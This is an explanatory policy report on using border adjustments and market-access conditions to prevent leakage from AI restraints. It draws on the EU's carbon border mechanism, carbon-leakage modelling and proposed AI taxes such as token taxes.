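# Border adjustments and market-access conditions for AI rules

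## Leakage, border adjustments and AI restraint

A country applies border adjustments and market-access conditions to imports so that foreign suppliers cannot undercut a rule that binds its own firms. A border adjustment is a charge on imports equal to what domestic producers pay under a tax or pricing scheme, sometimes with a rebate on exports. A market-access condition is a requirement that a product, supplier or country must meet before sales can begin. Governments have long put conditions on imported food and machinery, and the EU now charges a carbon price on some imports. Nobody appears to have tried a border adjustment for AI rules yet.

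Take bookkeeping. In some country AI systems draft the monthly accounts of small companies, and the government, worried about errors, orders that a qualified person check each set before the client gets it. The draft costs a bookkeeping firm €20 and the check another €40. A supplier across the border runs the same software, has no duty to check anything, and sells the accounts for €30. Some clients switch. The home firms have lost the work, and the clients who left now get the unchecked accounts that the government wanted to stop. (The case is an invention, figures included.)

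Handing the drafting to software is AI delegation, the use of AI systems for work or decisions that people would otherwise handle. The duty to check is an AI restraint, a law or tax that limits, conditions or raises the cost of handing work to AI. The damage done when clients switch is leakage, the part of the activity a rule suppresses at home that reappears abroad because of the rule.

Leakage includes only the unchecked work that moves abroad because of the rule. Suppose 1,000 companies had unchecked AI accounts before the rule. Afterwards, 800 of them get checked accounts from home firms and 200 get unchecked ones from abroad, but 50 of those 200 would have left anyway. The rule then ended 950 cases of unchecked AI bookkeeping at home and caused 150 of them to reappear abroad, so leakage is about 16%. Lost clients are counted separately, because when a client leaves for a foreign firm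 that checks its accounts anyway, with cheaper staff, the home firm loses just as much business but there is no leakage.

The term "leakage" comes from climate policy. S&P Global describes carbon leakage as companies moving production to regions with weaker climate policies, but it can also happen when buyers switch to suppliers in those regions. A fall in domestic emissions doesn't show whether a rule causes leakage. Silva (2026) reported in *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension* that emissions from industrial installations in the EU's carbon market fell by 3.3% in 2025, but that fall could reflect cleaner production, weak demand or leakage.

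### How the EU charges imports for carbon

The closest working model for an AI border adjustment is the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), established by Regulation (EU) 2023/956. Under the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS), a steel mill in the EU must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. It gets some allowances free and buys the rest. A mill outside the EU owes the EU nothing for its emissions, so its steel can be cheaper for that reason alone. CBAM makes the importer pay the difference in emissions costs.

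The European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* lists six sectors subject to the charge: cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers who bring in no more than 50 tonnes of metals, cement or fertiliser a year are exempt. According to the European Parliament's *CBAM* announcement of that threshold, 90% of importers are exempt, but the scheme still covers 99% of the emissions from imported iron, steel, aluminium and cement. The exemption works because a few large importers account for nearly all the emissions. AI use may be less concentrated, because a two-person office can run a great deal of AI work. It also can't be measured by weight, so a threshold would need a different unit.

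For goods above the threshold, the importer must establish the embedded emissions, meaning the emissions from making the good. The importer can use the foreign mill's actual figure, if an accredited verifier has checked it, or a default value, which the authority applies when the supplier gives no verified figure. The EU's default values are high and vary by country of origin. A clean mill therefore has a strong reason to measure its emissions, and even a dirty mill has a reason to withhold its figure only if it is worse than the default.

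The importer pays by buying certificates and surrendering them to the authorities, one for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Two things reduce the number. EU mills get part of their allowances free, so charging imports for every tonne would overcharge them; the importer therefore subtracts a matching amount. The importer also subtracts any carbon price already paid abroad. The formula for a tonne of steel in EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* comes to this:

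charge = (E − B × f) × P − C

Here E is the embedded emissions and B is a benchmark for that product, which the EU derives from the best-performing tenth of its own installations. The factor f is the share of the free allocation that remains in a given year, P is the certificate price, and C is the carbon price paid abroad.

Suppose producing a tonne of coil emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the benchmark is 1.4, and the mill paid no carbon price at home. For 2026 the factor is 97.5%, so the importer subtracts 1.365 tonnes and owes certificates for the remaining 0.635. At €82.32 a certificate, the charge is €52.27. For coil from a mill exactly at the benchmark, it would be only €2.88. In 2026, CBAM is therefore mostly a charge for emitting more than the best EU plants, and it becomes a charge on all emissions only as the free allowances disappear. Under a 2023 amendment to the EU's emissions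 trading directive, the factor falls to 95% in 2027 and 51.5% in 2030, and reaches zero in 2034. If nothing else changed, the charge on the original coil would be €105.29 in 2030 and €164.64 in 2034.

Those later figures may change. The Commission published a review of the ETS on 17 July 2026, and in September Peter Liese, who leads the European Parliament's work on the file, published a preliminary draft report. Neder (2026) objects in *EU ETS amendments*, a critique for the climate group Sandbag, that both would increase free allocation. If EU mills keep more free allowances, the amount subtracted from importers' charge should also rise, so that the charge still matches what EU producers pay.

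Implementing Regulation 2026/2498 sets the rules for deducting a carbon price paid abroad. Carbon taxes, levies and fees count, as do payments under mandatory trading schemes, including those of China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the UK (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). The foreign scheme must be binding on producers and must cover goods sold at home as well as exports. Otherwise a government could tax only shipments bound for the EU and keep the money. Importers can deduct only the net payment, after free allowances, refunds and other compensation. An independent certifier must confirm that amount unless the importer uses a default carbon price from the Commission. Importers who use default emissions must also use the default carbon price.

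The deduction therefore credits only payments. A country that cleaned up its steel industry by closing old furnaces would earn no deduction, although its exporters would gain from lower embedded emissions. This seriously limits the comparison with AI, because many AI restraints, including the bookkeeping rule, don't put a price on anything.

The UK has chosen a rougher method for its own scheme, which starts in 2027. Silva (2026), in *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027*, contrasts the EU's benchmarks, which differ by product and production route, with a British rate that covers a whole sector. The UK calculates the share of a sector's emissions covered by free allowances and adjusts the average carbon price accordingly. Its default values are global averages, regardless of origin. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, gave an illustrative rate of £9.69 a tonne. The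 British design is simpler for importers but reflects the emissions of an individual mill less closely. Anyone designing a charge on AI use would face the same choice with much poorer data.

The price of a CBAM certificate is a weighted average of EU allowance auction prices, calculated quarterly for 2026 and weekly from 2027, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*. *CBAM Certificates*, from Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, lists prices of €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 for the second. The latest price is €82.32, for the third quarter, according to Crane (2026), in *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*, on a Turkish environmental news site. Oral (2026), in *AB karbon faturasını artırdı* in the business newspaper Dünya, also reports the increase.

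Importers have accrued CBAM charges since January 2026, but as of December 2026 none has bought a certificate. *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026) gives the dates for buying and surrendering certificates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Transitional phase: importers report emissions and pay nothing |
| 1 January 2026 | The definitive regime begins, and imports start to create a liability |
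| 4 January 2027 | The Commission publishes the price for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 1 February 2027 | Certificate sales begin, including those for 2026 imports |
| End of each quarter from 2027 | Importers must hold certificates for at least half of the year's embedded emissions so far |
| 30 September 2027 | Deadline for the first declaration and the first surrender, both for 2026 imports |
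| 31 October 2027 | Last day to ask for a refund on spare certificates from 2026 |
| 1 January 2028 | Planned extension to 417 more products |
| 2034 | Free allowances end and the full charge applies |

There is a year of evidence on how firms prepare for the CBAM charge, but none on how they behave once they pay it. CBAM also charges imports without giving exporters a rebate, so an EU mill that sells to Brazil still bears its carbon cost there. A bookkeeping firm with clients abroad would be in the same position under any measure that applied only to imports.

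### Paying to enter and qualifying to enter

Under the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), high-emission steel can still enter the EU, but its importer pays more. A market-access condition excludes any product or supplier that doesn't meet the requirement, whatever the importer is willing to pay. In practice, schemes mix the two, and CBAM itself requires importers to get an authorisation before they bring in covered goods. But the difference determines which AI restraints each instrument can support.

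A border adjustment charges imports the equivalent of a payment that domestic suppliers make to their government. A tax on AI use is such a payment, but the €40 cost of the duty to check accounts goes to the person who does the checking. The government could estimate that cost and charge €40 on every set of foreign accounts, but a foreign supplier who already employs a checker would then pay twice, once in wages and once at the border. Fairness seems to require exempting that supplier, which would turn the charge into a requirement to check, with a financial penalty for failing to do so. However high the penalty, clients of suppliers who paid it instead of checking would still receive unchecked accounts. If the concern is errors, a better fit is a market-access condition that requires foreign accounts to undergo the same check as domestic ones before they are sold.

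A market-access condition fits better than a border adjustment, but it copes less well with missing information. When there is no good figure for a steel mill, CBAM uses a default value and trade continues. A market-access condition has no obvious equivalent. If the authority cannot tell whether a foreign office checked the accounts, it must either believe the office or shut it out, and a mistake either way is serious.

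### What kind of restraint, what kind of import

The bookkeeping rule limits how firms use AI in production, but it doesn't regulate the software itself. A government could instead set a standard for AI systems, such as requiring a bookkeeping model to pass an accuracy test before anyone sells or uses it. Much of the EU's AI Act is of this type. A government could also tax AI use, for example at a few cents per thousand tokens. Tokens are the units of text or other data that AI models take in and produce, and sellers often bill by the token.

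Imports can also involve AI in two ways. Directly imported AI is an AI service that a foreign supplier sells to a user in the regulating jurisdiction, as when a domestic bookkeeper subscribes to a model that runs on a foreign company's servers. Embedded AI use is the use of AI, only abroad, to make a good or service that is then imported. Examples are accounts that a foreign office prepared with AI for a domestic client, and an imported chair whose maker used AI to run its design office and production line.

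Directly imported AI is the easier problem for every kind of restraint. A limit on use applies to a domestic bookkeeper wherever the model comes from, so it needs no import measure here. A standard can apply to every model on sale, and a regulator can run the same accuracy test on foreign and domestic models. A tax paid by the user covers foreign models automatically. If the seller pays the tax, foreign sellers have to pay it too, or users will switch to their models, but the tax can be based on the invoice.

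Embedded AI use gives regulators none of these means of control. The foreign office's invoice lists a price for the accounts but not the tokens used to prepare them. Its model is never placed on the home market, so home regulators don't get to test it. A requirement that a person check the accounts abroad is a production-method rule, a rule about how something was made. Compliance may leave no trace in the finished product, since checked and unchecked accounts can contain the same figures. Steel presents this difficulty too, because inspecting a coil doesn't reveal the emissions from making it, but a verifier can visit the steel mill, which is large and fixed in place. It is harder to verify how an office uses AI that it rents by the hour.

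A border measure that covered only directly imported AI could miss leakage one step down the supply chain. The EU took roughly that approach with carbon and is now changing it. CBAM at first covered almost nothing but raw materials. A Council text republished in June 2026 by EACCNY, the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York, describes the risk that EU manufacturers will pay more for their steel and aluminium and lose sales to finished products from abroad, with the emissions still outside the EU.

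On 1 December 2026 the two legislatures struck a provisional deal to close it, which the Council of the EU announced in *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Both still have to adopt the deal formally. It adds 417 products made largely of steel and aluminium and would raise the value of imports in the scheme from about €111 billion to €265 billion a year, according to Silva's *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause* (2026). To be included, a product must have carbon-related costs of at least 5% of its total cost, imports must hold at least 10% of the EU market for it, and its production must emit at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Commission had proposed adding about 180 products, and Parliament 457.

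The parallel for AI is close. If a government taxes the foreign models that domestic bookkeepers rent but not accounts prepared abroad, it gives businesses a reason to buy their accounts abroad. The EU's selection tests could in principle work here too, because a government could identify the services where AI makes up a large share of total costs and imports are already substantial. But while the EU could estimate the carbon in a washing machine from the steel in it, nobody has a comparable figure for the AI used to prepare a set of accounts.

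Whichever import a measure targets, it is subject to two principles of the World Trade Organization (WTO), found in both its agreement on goods (GATT) and its agreement on services (GATS). Most-favoured-nation treatment requires a member to treat another member's goods or services no less favourably than like ones from any other country. National treatment requires it to treat imports no less favourably than the like products of its own firms.

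CBAM shows where each principle applies. Russia opened a WTO dispute over it in 2025, and several other trading partners object to it. The UK will exempt goods from the EU, the wider European Economic Area and Switzerland from its own scheme from 1 January 2027, and the EU plans to exempt UK goods a year later, as Silva (2026) reported in *Free allocation alignment underpins UK-EU mutual CBAM accord*. Importers of goods from elsewhere will still have to pay, and that difference by origin raises a most-favoured-nation question. The subtraction for free allowances is a matter of national treatment, because without it a foreign mill would pay for tonnes that an EU mill emits free of charge. The bookkeeping country would face the same test if it rejected unchecked accounts from foreign firms while its inspectors ignored domestic firms that skipped the check.

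## Finding out whether a rule leaks, and how much an import measure could recover

Import measures cost money to run, raise prices and annoy trading partners. Before adopting one, a government needs to estimate how much its rule leaks and where the lost activity goes, because a border measure can affect only work that crosses the border.

### Where the work goes

In the simplest form of leakage, imports replace home output, as when the bookkeeping clients switched to a supplier across the border. A home firm can also move production by opening an office abroad, preparing the accounts there without the check, and selling them to its old clients. In both cases the accounts enter as imports, so an import measure can apply to them.

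An import measure can't recover the export business that home firms lose. Suppose a home firm keeps the books of companies in a third country, and those companies switch to a foreign supplier with no duty to check the accounts. The unchecked accounts then go from one foreign country to another and never cross the home border.

AI developers may respond too, by relocating or withholding products. If a developer moves its offices abroad but still sells to bookkeepers at home, the move doesn't change how much bookkeeping is done by AI. Relocation matters mainly for rules about building AI, such as a limit on training large models, because the restricted activity then moves abroad. Withholding a product reduces AI use at home, which is a loss to users there but not leakage, and need not increase AI use elsewhere.

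Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz (2024), in *The European Union's CBAM*, describe another route for carbon leakage. When a region burns less fuel, world fuel prices fall and other countries burn more, and a border charge does little to prevent this. Computing capacity might work the same way. If a large economy restrained AI use while chips were scarce, the idle capacity would get cheaper and users abroad would probably take some of it. A small country's restraint would hardly change the price.

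### Calculating the leakage rate

The rate compares two changes, both caused by the rule:

leakage rate = rise in the activity abroad ÷ fall in the activity at home

Weitzel and Peterson (2012), in *Border Carbon Adjustment*, define carbon leakage as the rise in foreign emissions divided by the cut in emissions at home. For AI restraints, leakage can be measured the same way, using delegated work instead of emissions. Suppose a rule cuts delegated work at home by 50 units, where a unit might be a thousand sets of accounts. Foreign delegated work rises by 20 units, of which 12 serve the home market and 8 serve third markets. Leakage is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%, and delegated work worldwide falls by 30 units.

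A perfect import measure would eliminate the 12 units. The other 8 would remain, so leakage would still be 8 ÷ 50, or 16%. "Perfect" here means that the measure catches every import and that returning clients get work, such as checked accounts, that involves no AI delegation in the restricted sense. Under a tax on AI use, some of the returning work would be AI work on which home firms pay the tax. If 4 units came back this way, the fall at home would be 46 units instead of 50, and leakage would be about 17%.

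Nobody can observe either change directly, because both depend on what would have happened without the rule. Foreign offices would be handing more bookkeeping to AI anyway. A government therefore needs a comparison, such as imports of payroll services that the rule doesn't cover, or bookkeeping imports in a similar country without such a rule. Even then, trade statistics record what buyers paid for a service, not how the supplier produced it. Converting the extra spending into sets of accounts gives only an upper limit on the 12 units, because some of the new foreign suppliers will employ people to check the accounts, and it can't be used to estimate the 8.

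A forecast of leakage made before the rule takes effect has to rely on the features of the industry. Roques, Bourcier and Malleret (2025), in *The EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*, list features that make an industry likely to leak carbon, including a high share of carbon costs in total costs, little ability to pass those costs on to customers, heavy exposure to trade and a global rather than regional market. Fixed investment also matters, because a steelmaker that is still paying off a blast furnace won't leave quickly.

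Judged by that list, the bookkeeping rule looks likely to leak. The check raises a firm's cost from €20 to €60 per set of accounts, finished accounts can be sent instantly, and a client can change supplier at the end of the month. National accounting rules and language might still keep much of the market local. A limit on AI triage in emergency rooms would hardly leak at all, since few patients will go abroad for emergency care.

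### What simulations of carbon charges find

*The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri, 2012) compares the results of a 2012 Energy Modeling Forum study that tested border adjustments in a dozen economic models. Every model started from the same data, and in each a coalition of developed countries cut its own emissions by enough to lower the world's by 10%. Leakage ranged from 5% to 19%, with a mean of 12%. Adding a charge on imports and a rebate on exports reduced leakage to between 2% and 12%, with a mean of 8%.

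A border adjustment removed about a third of the leakage, even with an export rebate, which CBAM doesn't have. It helped industry more, as the coalition's output of energy-intensive, heavily traded goods fell by 1% on average, compared with 2.8% without the adjustment. It also moved much of the policy's cost to other countries. The coalition lost three times as much GDP as the rest of the world without the adjustment, but the losses were equal with it.

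The remaining leakage came largely through fuel prices. Weitzel and Peterson, whose institute contributed one of the models, explain that cheaper fuel abroad caused more leakage than relocated production did.

*EU CBAM could offer less protection to steelmakers than free ETS allowances* (Haas, 2026) reports an October 2026 simulation by Christoph Böhringer and Knut Einar Rosendahl for the Swedish research organisation SNS. With neither free allowances nor CBAM, extra emissions elsewhere would cancel 28.5% of Europe's reductions, a higher share than the 2012 figure. Europe acts alone in this simulation, which probably explains some of the difference, and a country that restrained AI alone should expect the same disadvantage. Free allowances bring leakage down to 16.9%, and CBAM in their place brings it to 16.0%. CBAM therefore removes 44% of the leakage that would occur without protection,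 but leaves leakage only 0.9 percentage points lower than the free allowances it is replacing.

Free allowances do nearly as well because they help EU mills sell both at home and abroad. In the simulation, heavy industry in Europe outside Sweden loses 1.3% of its output under free allowances and 2.6% under CBAM. For the bookkeeping rule, the nearest equivalent would be a subsidy for the check, which would also protect firms with foreign clients but would cost the public €40 per set of accounts.

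The export side may be the larger part of the problem. Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements*, modelled 131 manufacturing sectors and raised the EU's carbon price from $15 to $105 a tonne. In the average sector, EU imports rose by 11% and exports fell by 9.4%. The effect on global emissions depended on what the EU did at the border:

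| Measure that accompanies the higher carbon price | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85% |
| CBAM for the few sectors it now covers | 0.87% |
| Tariff that returns imports to their earlier level | 0.97% |
| The same tariff plus a matching export subsidy | 1.28% |
| CBAM for all sectors, with truthful emissions data | 1.43% |

The all-sector CBAM does better partly because it goes beyond recovering leakage and charges for all the carbon in imports, including goods that the EU would have bought anyway. The tariff and subsidy only reverse the carbon price's effects on trade, and the tariff provides a little over a quarter of their combined improvement. With the same proportions, fewer than 6 of the 20 units in the invented case would serve the home market, and a perfect import measure would leave leakage at about 29%. Local bookkeepers probably export much less than EU manufacturers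 do, so an import measure would work better for their rule. It might work less well for design studios or software firms.

Campolmi and colleagues calculate their tariff from how buyers and sellers respond to prices and how much energy contributes to output, so they don't need to know how much carbon foreign firms emit. That makes the method attractive for AI, because it is hard to see what happens inside a foreign office. But the estimates of those responses come from detailed trade data on manufactured goods, and a government would need comparable estimates for services that customers buy online.

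*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) sets a more demanding standard by measuring how far trade policy can make up for governments that price carbon too low or not at all. In its model of 18 industries, the best possible border taxes cut global emissions by a further 1.3%. That is 3.4% of the excess emissions caused by free-riding, so the 3.4% isn't comparable with the share of leakage recovered in the other studies.

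They give three reasons for the poor result. The taxes use industry averages for each country, so no single foreign firm can lower its tax by cutting its own emissions. The taxes also don't apply to goods that foreigners make for themselves, and they lower the price of fuel. The first two reasons apply to AI with little change. A charge with the same default value for every foreign office would give none of them a reason to hand less work to AI. A great deal of the AI use abroad also serves people there, so the charge would not reach it.

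A climate club, whose members penalise trade with countries that haven't adopted the club's carbon price, did far better in the same model. It achieved 33% to 68% of the emissions cut possible under ideal global carbon pricing, depending on who started it. With the EU and the United States as founders, every other country joined at a price of $53 a tonne, and global emissions fell by 18.6%. With China as a third founder, the price could rise to $89, and emissions fell by 28%.

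Weitzel and Peterson are much less hopeful about using border charges as a threat, since in their simulations even high charges didn't make joining worthwhile for China or India. The results differ partly because the threats differ in size. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, club members jointly design penalties to take as much as possible from outsiders, while an ordinary border adjustment is tied to the carbon in the goods.

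The percentages in these studies shouldn't be applied to AI. The modellers had emissions measurements and long records of trade in steel or cement, and a service that runs on rented software can move to another country faster than a mill can. The list of what an import measure misses does apply to AI.

### What has happened under CBAM so far

Actual carbon leakage has been hard to find. Mehling and colleagues describe the evidence as sparse, and attribute that to modest climate policies. For many years an EU allowance was priced under €20, and exposed industries got allowances free. Much polluting production did move abroad, but mostly for cheaper labour and energy. The record shows that a low carbon price with free allowances causes little leakage, but it is a poor guide to what happens at four or five times that price without free allowances.

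CBAM has already affected trade, even though importers only had to report emissions until 2026. Vriz, Cojoianu and colleagues (2026, *Nature Climate Change*) matched individual Indian steel firms' shipments with independent estimates of their emissions. High-emission firms sold significantly less to the EU during the reporting phase, while low-emission firms kept up their exports. High-emission firms also cut their prices, according to a summary by the University of Edinburgh Business School (2025), where two of the researchers work.

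This is good evidence that exporters respond, but weaker evidence that emissions fell. Roques and colleagues warn of reshuffling, in which a country sends its cleaner steel to the EU and its dirtier steel elsewhere without changing how it makes either. The same could easily happen with bookkeeping. A foreign office with ten qualified checkers could assign all ten to clients in the regulating country and stop checking everyone else's accounts. It would comply fully without checking any more accounts than before.

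Other early figures are harder to interpret. *Carbon at the Gate*, a student thesis, compares EU importers with similar ones outside the EU and estimates that the reporting rules cut covered imports by 34.4%, apparently for a short time. EUROMETAL's *EUROFER* (2026) reports that EU steel imports fell 5% in the first half of 2026, the first months in which imports created a liability, but this raw total also reflects demand and other trade measures. Dolphin (2026), in a working paper for the European Central Bank, estimates that the charge adds only 0.1% to the value of all EU imports.

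Shi, Zhang and Meinerding (2026), in *Climate policy is costly for firms*, found that when negotiators agreed on CBAM in December 2022, shares in European companies with non-EU suppliers in the affected industries fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to other companies. They infer that importers will bear a substantial part of the charge themselves. An AI measure would presumably also impose costs on businesses that buy their accounts abroad.

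CBAM may have had its largest effect on foreign governments. Mehling and colleagues report that many countries that trade with the EU sped up or expanded their plans for carbon pricing in response to it. Some may have had other reasons as well, but CBAM gave them a clear financial one, since a government that charges its own mills keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. A tax on AI use with a similar deduction for tax paid abroad could create the same motive, but a duty to check accounts could not, because it raises no revenue.

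### What is known about AI rules

The evidence on leakage from AI rules consists of warnings, surveys and a few product delays, with no estimate like those for carbon. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage" would move AI development to places with little oversight. OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules, and a warning about development is weak evidence of where bookkeepers' clients will go.

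Abiri also cites a survey by Tech Nation, an organisation for technology founders, in which 43% of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. The accompanying evidence pointed to shortages of capital and specialised talent. Regulation is unlikely to be the main cause, because the UK has taken a lighter approach to AI than the EU (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). The survey also doesn't show how many of these founders will actually move.

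Companies have withheld products from the EU, usually temporarily. Google excluded the EU when it opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023, then launched it there two months later after discussions with the Irish data protection regulator. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached EU iPhones the following spring. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal model in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

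None of these rules limited handing work to AI. The companies that gave the explanations were arguing with regulators at the time, so they may have overstated the law's role. But the cases do show that a large developer will sometimes forgo a rich market for months rather than accept its terms. A government that sets a market-access condition should expect some suppliers to stay away and its own firms to complain that competitors abroad have better tools.

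Abiri reports that a mandatory security assessment in China delayed ERNIE Bot, the chatbot of the Chinese search company Baidu, by about six months in 2023. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, so Baidu's most obvious foreign rival could not openly take its customers during the delay. In a market open to foreign chatbots, the same delay might have done Baidu much more harm.

Abiri thinks well-designed rules do little harm to competitiveness and may even help it. He relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who traces Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. He also gives examples from other fields. Financial firms that tested products under the supervision of the UK's regulator raised 15% more funding. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to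 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut by 58% the time it took to clear outside data for use.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks all regulation drives business away. But the examples concern clearer procedures, faster regulators and better records. None of them obliges a firm to pay people for work that software could do, whereas a duty to check every set of accounts does. Abiri also doesn't claim that rules are always cheap. He says the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

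Two of his other figures suggest that restraints on AI use will leak more over time. He reports that the price of running a model of a given ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. If cheaper software brought the draft accounts down from €20 to €2, a home firm would still pay €40 for the check, so its total cost would rise from three times to 21 times that of a firm that doesn't check. He also reports that the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in about a year. He argues that racing ahead is therefore pointless, and he may be right, but the smaller lead also means that a foreign office will soon have software as good as anything at home.

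The argument that AI rules do little harm to competitiveness is therefore strongest for standards that developers can meet once and for taxes that are small relative to the price of the service. It is weakest for rules that require human labor in work that AI does cheaply.

### Which aims leakage defeats

A high leakage rate means failure only if the activity abroad causes the harm that the rule was meant to prevent. A government can check this by asking who is worse off when a unit of delegated work moves abroad.

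| Aim | What counts against it in the 50-unit case | What a perfect import measure leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Protect home clients from unchecked AI work | The 12 units sold to the home market | Nothing |
| Reduce AI delegation worldwide | All 20 foreign units | 8 units |
| Keep home firms competitive | All lost sales, including sales lost to foreign firms that use no AI | Lost export sales |

A rule that protects people from automated decisions can still protect them despite a great deal of leakage. Suppose the law requires a person to make the final decision whenever a lender turns down an applicant. If it covers every lender that deals with residents, a bank can't avoid it by moving its loan office abroad, and how that bank treats applicants in other countries is outside the law's purpose. A law that covered only domestic lenders would not protect residents who applied to foreign ones. The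 EU's General Data Protection Regulation similarly restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and it applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU.

If the aim is to slow AI worldwide, every foreign unit counts, and so does any extra use that cheaper computing encourages. Whether 40% leakage is tolerable then depends on the kind of harm. Carbon emissions and accounting errors add up, so a policy that leaks 40% still achieves 60% of its benefit. But if the harm would come from one exceptionally dangerous system, a single developer that moves abroad to finish it could cancel most of the benefit, even if leakage is otherwise low. An average leakage rate doesn't measure that risk, and an import charge on bookkeeping wouldn't affect it.

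Measuring competitiveness instead requires counting every lost client. An import measure aimed at AI use would recover only part of that business, because some clients leave for cheaper human bookkeepers. It would also raise costs for every home company that buys accounts from abroad, and some of those companies also face foreign competition.

Governments often have several of these aims at once, and the people affected will press for different ones. The government in the bookkeeping example acted because it was worried about errors in its own companies' accounts, so it is concerned only with the 12 imported units, but its bookkeeping firms will raise the other 8.

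## Designing a charge on imported AI use

Suppose a bookkeeping office abroad keeps a large domestic company's books for €100,000 a year. The work takes 2 billion tokens a year at €5 per million, so the office spends €10,000 on AI. Suppose also that the home government taxes AI use by domestic bookkeepers and wants imports to bear the same tax. It has to decide what to tax, who pays and at what rate. It also has to decide whether to credit tax the office has already paid abroad, and whether to refund domestic firms when they export.

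### What to tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI companies and employers who automate, along with general tax reforms. For a border charge, the most important choice is where in the supply chain the tax applies. In the bookkeeping example, a data center sells computing power to an AI developer, the developer sells tokens to the office, and the office sells accounts to the client. Only the last sale has to cross the home border.

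A tax on data centers is easy to collect because the buildings don't move and utilities already meter their electricity. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy describes a US House bill that would charge data centers with more than a megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour. But Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies may respond by seeking the lowest tax and moving computation offshore. A matching charge on imported accounts would require estimating the electricity used to process 2 billion tokens in a data center whose location the bookkeeping office may not know.

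Taxing computation directly requires a unit for measuring it. US Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of data, which Leahey (2026) counts among the bill's odd choices. At roughly four bytes a token, the text in the bookkeeping contract would come to 800,000 units, whether the office used a small model or one that needed a hundred times as much computation.

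A tax on AI revenue does not require a unit of AI use, but someone has to decide which revenue comes from AI. When the office rents a model, the developer earns €10,000 from AI and the office earns €100,000 from bookkeeping. If a foreign software company sold the same accounts as a fully automatic service, all €100,000 might count as AI revenue. Two nearly identical services would then have tax bases that differ tenfold. Faivre and Cen describe "AI-ness" as difficult to define, and the difficulty is greater further down the supply chain, where suppliers combine AI with other work.

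A government can tax all payments to foreign suppliers without information about AI, because the tax base is the invoiced amount. But the tax also covers payments to foreign offices where people do the work.

### The token tax and the accounts it misses

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose taxing AI close to the point of use. An AI company would owe the government a percentage of what it bills customers for tokens when they run its models. Cloud companies, which run the computers, would check the token counts and report the tax due.

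The tax is due in the country where the user is. A developer can't avoid it by moving its data centers, because use in Greece is taxed in Greece even if the model runs in Texas. Countries with no AI companies of their own would collect revenue too. This approach works well for directly imported AI, since users in a country face the same rate on foreign and domestic models.

A percentage tax also has an advantage over a fixed sum per token because, as Irwin and colleagues point out, tokens aren't a standard unit. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count also varies by language. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin likewise asks how anyone would identify one token. A fixed tax of €0.50 per million tokens would cost the bookkeeping office €1,000, the same as a 10% tax. If the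 office switched to a model that split the same documents into 2.6 billion tokens, the fixed tax would rise to €1,300.

The drawback of a percentage is that the tax rises and falls with the price. If the price of tokens halved, the tax on the contract would fall to €500, even though AI would be doing just as much of the bookkeeping.

The percentage tax that Irwin and colleagues propose weakens one of their arguments for taxing tokens rather than FLOPs, the individual arithmetic operations that a computer performs. They argue that a developer that halves the computation behind 1,000 tokens would halve its FLOP tax but pay the same token tax. This is true of a fixed tax per token. Under a percentage tax, it is true only if the developer keeps the saving. If competition forces the developer to halve its price, the token tax halves as well. Irwin and colleagues concede that a FLOP tax may be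 easier to audit, and they are open to combining the two.

For trade in services, their most important choice is to tax only final consumption, so as not to discourage investment in AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe would pay the tax, but a bookkeeping firm would not, because it uses tokens to produce a service that it sells. Home and foreign bookkeepers would then compete on equal terms, and a border charge would have no home tax to match. The tax would also not discourage firms from handing bookkeeping to AI.

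If the government drops the exemption, a home firm that uses 2 billion tokens pays €1,000. The foreign office's AI provider bills it abroad, where the home tax does not apply, so the imported accounts carry no tax on the tokens used to prepare them. Taxing AI use at the user's location stops developers from avoiding the tax by moving their computers, but it does not cover users abroad.

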